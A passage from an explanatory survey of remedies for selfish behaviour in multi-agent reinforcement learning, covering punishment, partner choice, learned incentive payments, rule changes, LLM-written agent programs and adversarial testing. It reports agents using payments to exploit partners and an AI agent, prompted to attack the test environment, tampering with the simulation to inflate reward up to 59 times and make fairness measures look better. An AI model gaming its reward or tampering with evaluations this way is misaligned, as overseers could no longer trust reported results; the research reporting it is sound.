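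Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup where agents can disable each other for five rounds. A PPO learner and a switching agent earned 16 points together, compared with 18 for a PPO learner and an always-kind agent, and 14 for two PPO learners. These averages are too uncertain to rank, but punishment clearly hurt the punisher too, because a disabled partner cannot clean the river. The switching agent tried to disable its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with about 31,000 times for the kind agent. The method has so far been limited to two players, which avoids the problem of working out whom to punish.

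### Choosing whom to deal with

Agents in a larger population can avoid a defector instead of punishing it. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained groups of Q-learners on the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each agent only with its own points. In every round, each agent saw the others' most recent actions and chose a partner, which could not refuse.

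Partner choice rewards cooperation later. An agent scores 1 point less by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. If a good record also brings the agent extra games with cooperators, each worth 3 points, then more than one extra game for every three acts of cooperation outweighs the lost points.

The trouble is that defectors also look for cooperators. With partner choice, the population went through several phases:

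- At first the agents chose partners badly and learned to defect.
- From about episode 2,500, they learned to pick cooperators and defect on them.
- From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to retaliate, and exploitation declined.
- By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game.
- After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played tit-for-tat and the population was fairly stable.

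Agents paired at random never got past the first phase. This shows that selfish learners can discover reciprocity if the environment rewards a good reputation, but only after a long period in which the same freedom to choose partners helps exploiters find victims.

The outcome also depended on how often agents tried random actions. Agents that explored too little never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes, and those that explored too much reached it faster but cooperated less. Because the agents had short memories, one that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, so others chose it less often. In some phases unconditional cooperators received the highest rewards, because they benefited from the punishments without the losses that came with punishing. A longer record would help distinguish punishers from exploiters, provided that an exploiter could not discard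 its record by taking a new name.

### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also make cooperation worthwhile by rewarding it. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other 1.5 of its own points each time the other cooperates. Even if the first player defects, the second earns 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. When the second cooperates, the first still nets 2.5, so both do better than in mutual defection.

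*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method by which agents learn how to reward each other. Each agent has a second neural network that decides how much reward to give the others, based on what they do. The recipients update their policies using these rewards plus their own, and all the agents play again. The giver then works out how the rewards it gave changed the recipients' updates, and adjusts them to raise its own return after deducting the rewards it gives. LIO is a form of opponent shaping that works through these rewards instead of moves in the game.

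In the game Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, which opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Independent learners never scored above zero. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, because one learned to reward the other for pulling the lever. In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Giving ordinary learners an action for rewarding each other worked in only some of the runs, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

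Agents can also abuse this channel. When an LIO agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner, the learner ended up cooperating while the LIO agent defected. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from using payments to exploit others. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review of such methods, points out that an agent that lets others influence its reward has to trust their judgement.

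Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent that gives incentives can betray that trust. He measured exploitation by how much better an agent would have done as an independent learner. He lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1, so that independent learners did best to stay where they were and score 0. One of two LIO agents first rewarded the other for pulling the lever, then stopped. The other kept pulling it and losing reward, because the earlier incentives had reinforced the habit.

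Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. The exploitation stopped, but so did the cooperation, and both agents went back to scoring 0. This was a demanding test, because an agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever and the door gives only 1.1. Both agents benefit only if the payment falls between those two figures, so a payment slightly too low or too high leaves one of them worse off than no deal.

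In Cleanup, the agent that paid the cleaning agent ended with about −60 points and the cleaner with about +100, whereas two independent learners would have earned about 5 each. Whenever the payer reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The total rose from 10 points to 40, so a researcher who looked only at the total would have considered this a success.

### Changing the rules

The most direct rule change is to remove the means of harm. If apples grow back on a timer, as in Gathering, disabling the beam would end the attacks without changing the supply of apples. But a weapon may also prevent a resource from collapsing, as the beam did in Perolat and colleagues' harvesting game, so a designer has to check for this before removing the weapon.

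Property rules can achieve the same result with less conflict. The earlier experiments with walls suggest that an agent conserves apples it can keep for itself, and that a defensible area can give one agent a lasting advantage over the others. Dividing the orchard equally would avoid that inequality, as long as something other than the agents' own aggression enforces the boundaries.

A sanction deters an act if the fine times the chance of receiving it exceeds the gain. With a fine of 50 points and an apple worth 1, a 2% chance of a fine cancels the gain from one extra apple. Getting agents to impose the fine is harder. An agent that does so loses a point and mostly benefits the others, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to somebody else. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, the envy term gave agents a reason to impose fines. A central authority could impose them without making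 any agent envious, but it would need to detect offences reliably and resist manipulation.

When language models write the agents' programs, a designer can also change the information the models receive. Gallego's group measures made little difference to the harvest in Gathering but helped considerably in Cleanup. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the measures raised the whole group's earnings from 1.79 to 2.75 points per step and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the group's earnings rose from 1.14 to 1.37.

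Gallego's explanation is that opposite mistakes can produce the same average reward. If too few agents clean, pollution stops the apples from growing, and if too many clean, the group wastes effort. But low sustainability points to too little cleaning, and low equality points to too much, because the cleaners work while the others eat. Given these measures, the models wrote programs that adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution.

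In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, redesigned the prompts, feedback and helper functions for the model that wrote the programs. It introduced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually rotating cleaning duty, in every run where its goal was to raise the return of the worst-off agent in Cleanup, but in none where its gowas to raise the group's total return. With Gemini writing the programs, the worst-off agent's return rose from below −80 to 290, while the group's total return was only about 1% lower than under the programs designed to maximise it.

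A weakness of this remedy is that a program can improve the measures without improving what they stand for. Gallego separately prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the test environment, and it found five ways to tamper with the simulation. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and also made the group measures look better.

### How to test a remedy

A remedy that works when agents play copies of themselves may fail when they face a selfish partner. In the Coin Game, pure cooperators scored best when paired with their own copies but had by far the worst safety score, which measures how well an agent does against a selfish partner. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on both players' rewards were also vulnerable to selfish partners.

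Selfish agents trained to defeat the remedy are harder opponents than ones that already exist, so Lerer and Peysakhovich froze their agents and trained new selfish learners against them in the Coin Game. The learners exploited the pure cooperator but learned to cooperate with the reciprocating agent, which left both players better off. In Morri and colleagues' similar experiment with pre-trained agents, the PPO learner could have found a way to exploit the frozen agent but learned to cooperate instead.

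A learner's failure to find a weakness is limited evidence that none exists. Lerer and Peysakhovich noticed that new learners made slow progress against a fully trained selfish agent because the trained agent reached the coins first. A researcher who stopped such a test early could wrongly conclude that the agent was safe when it was only hard to learn against. KataGo likewise looked secure after its defensive training until researchers trained a new adversary.

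Tests also need to include partners from separate training runs and partners with different learning methods. High prices among simulated sellers collapsed when the sellers met new partners, which shows how much apparent cooperation can depend on familiarity. In CleanUp-Lite, Morri and colleagues' kind agent tried to disable a PPO partner nearly three times as often as it tried to disable its own copy. Gallego's group-feedback experiments did not include this test, since every agent in a game ran the same program.

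Finally, researchers should check how the remedy affects harmless partners. M-FOS agents, for example, cooperated with each other but exploited ordinary learners. A remedy that produced such agents would pass a self-match test and a safety test, even though the agents would exploit less sophisticated partners. Reporting each agent's return separately would reveal the exploitation, as it did for the payer in Chelărescu's version of Cleanup.

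Few of these remedies have evidence from large models. The results for inequity aversion, reciprocating agents, reciprocal Q-augmentation, partner choice and learned payments come from small networks in simple games, and the considerate agents acted in small grid worlds. Advantage Alignment has worked on a language model with 7 billion parameters, but only in three short games. The group-feedback experiments used much larger commercial models, but they changed only the programs those models wrote, not the models themselves.
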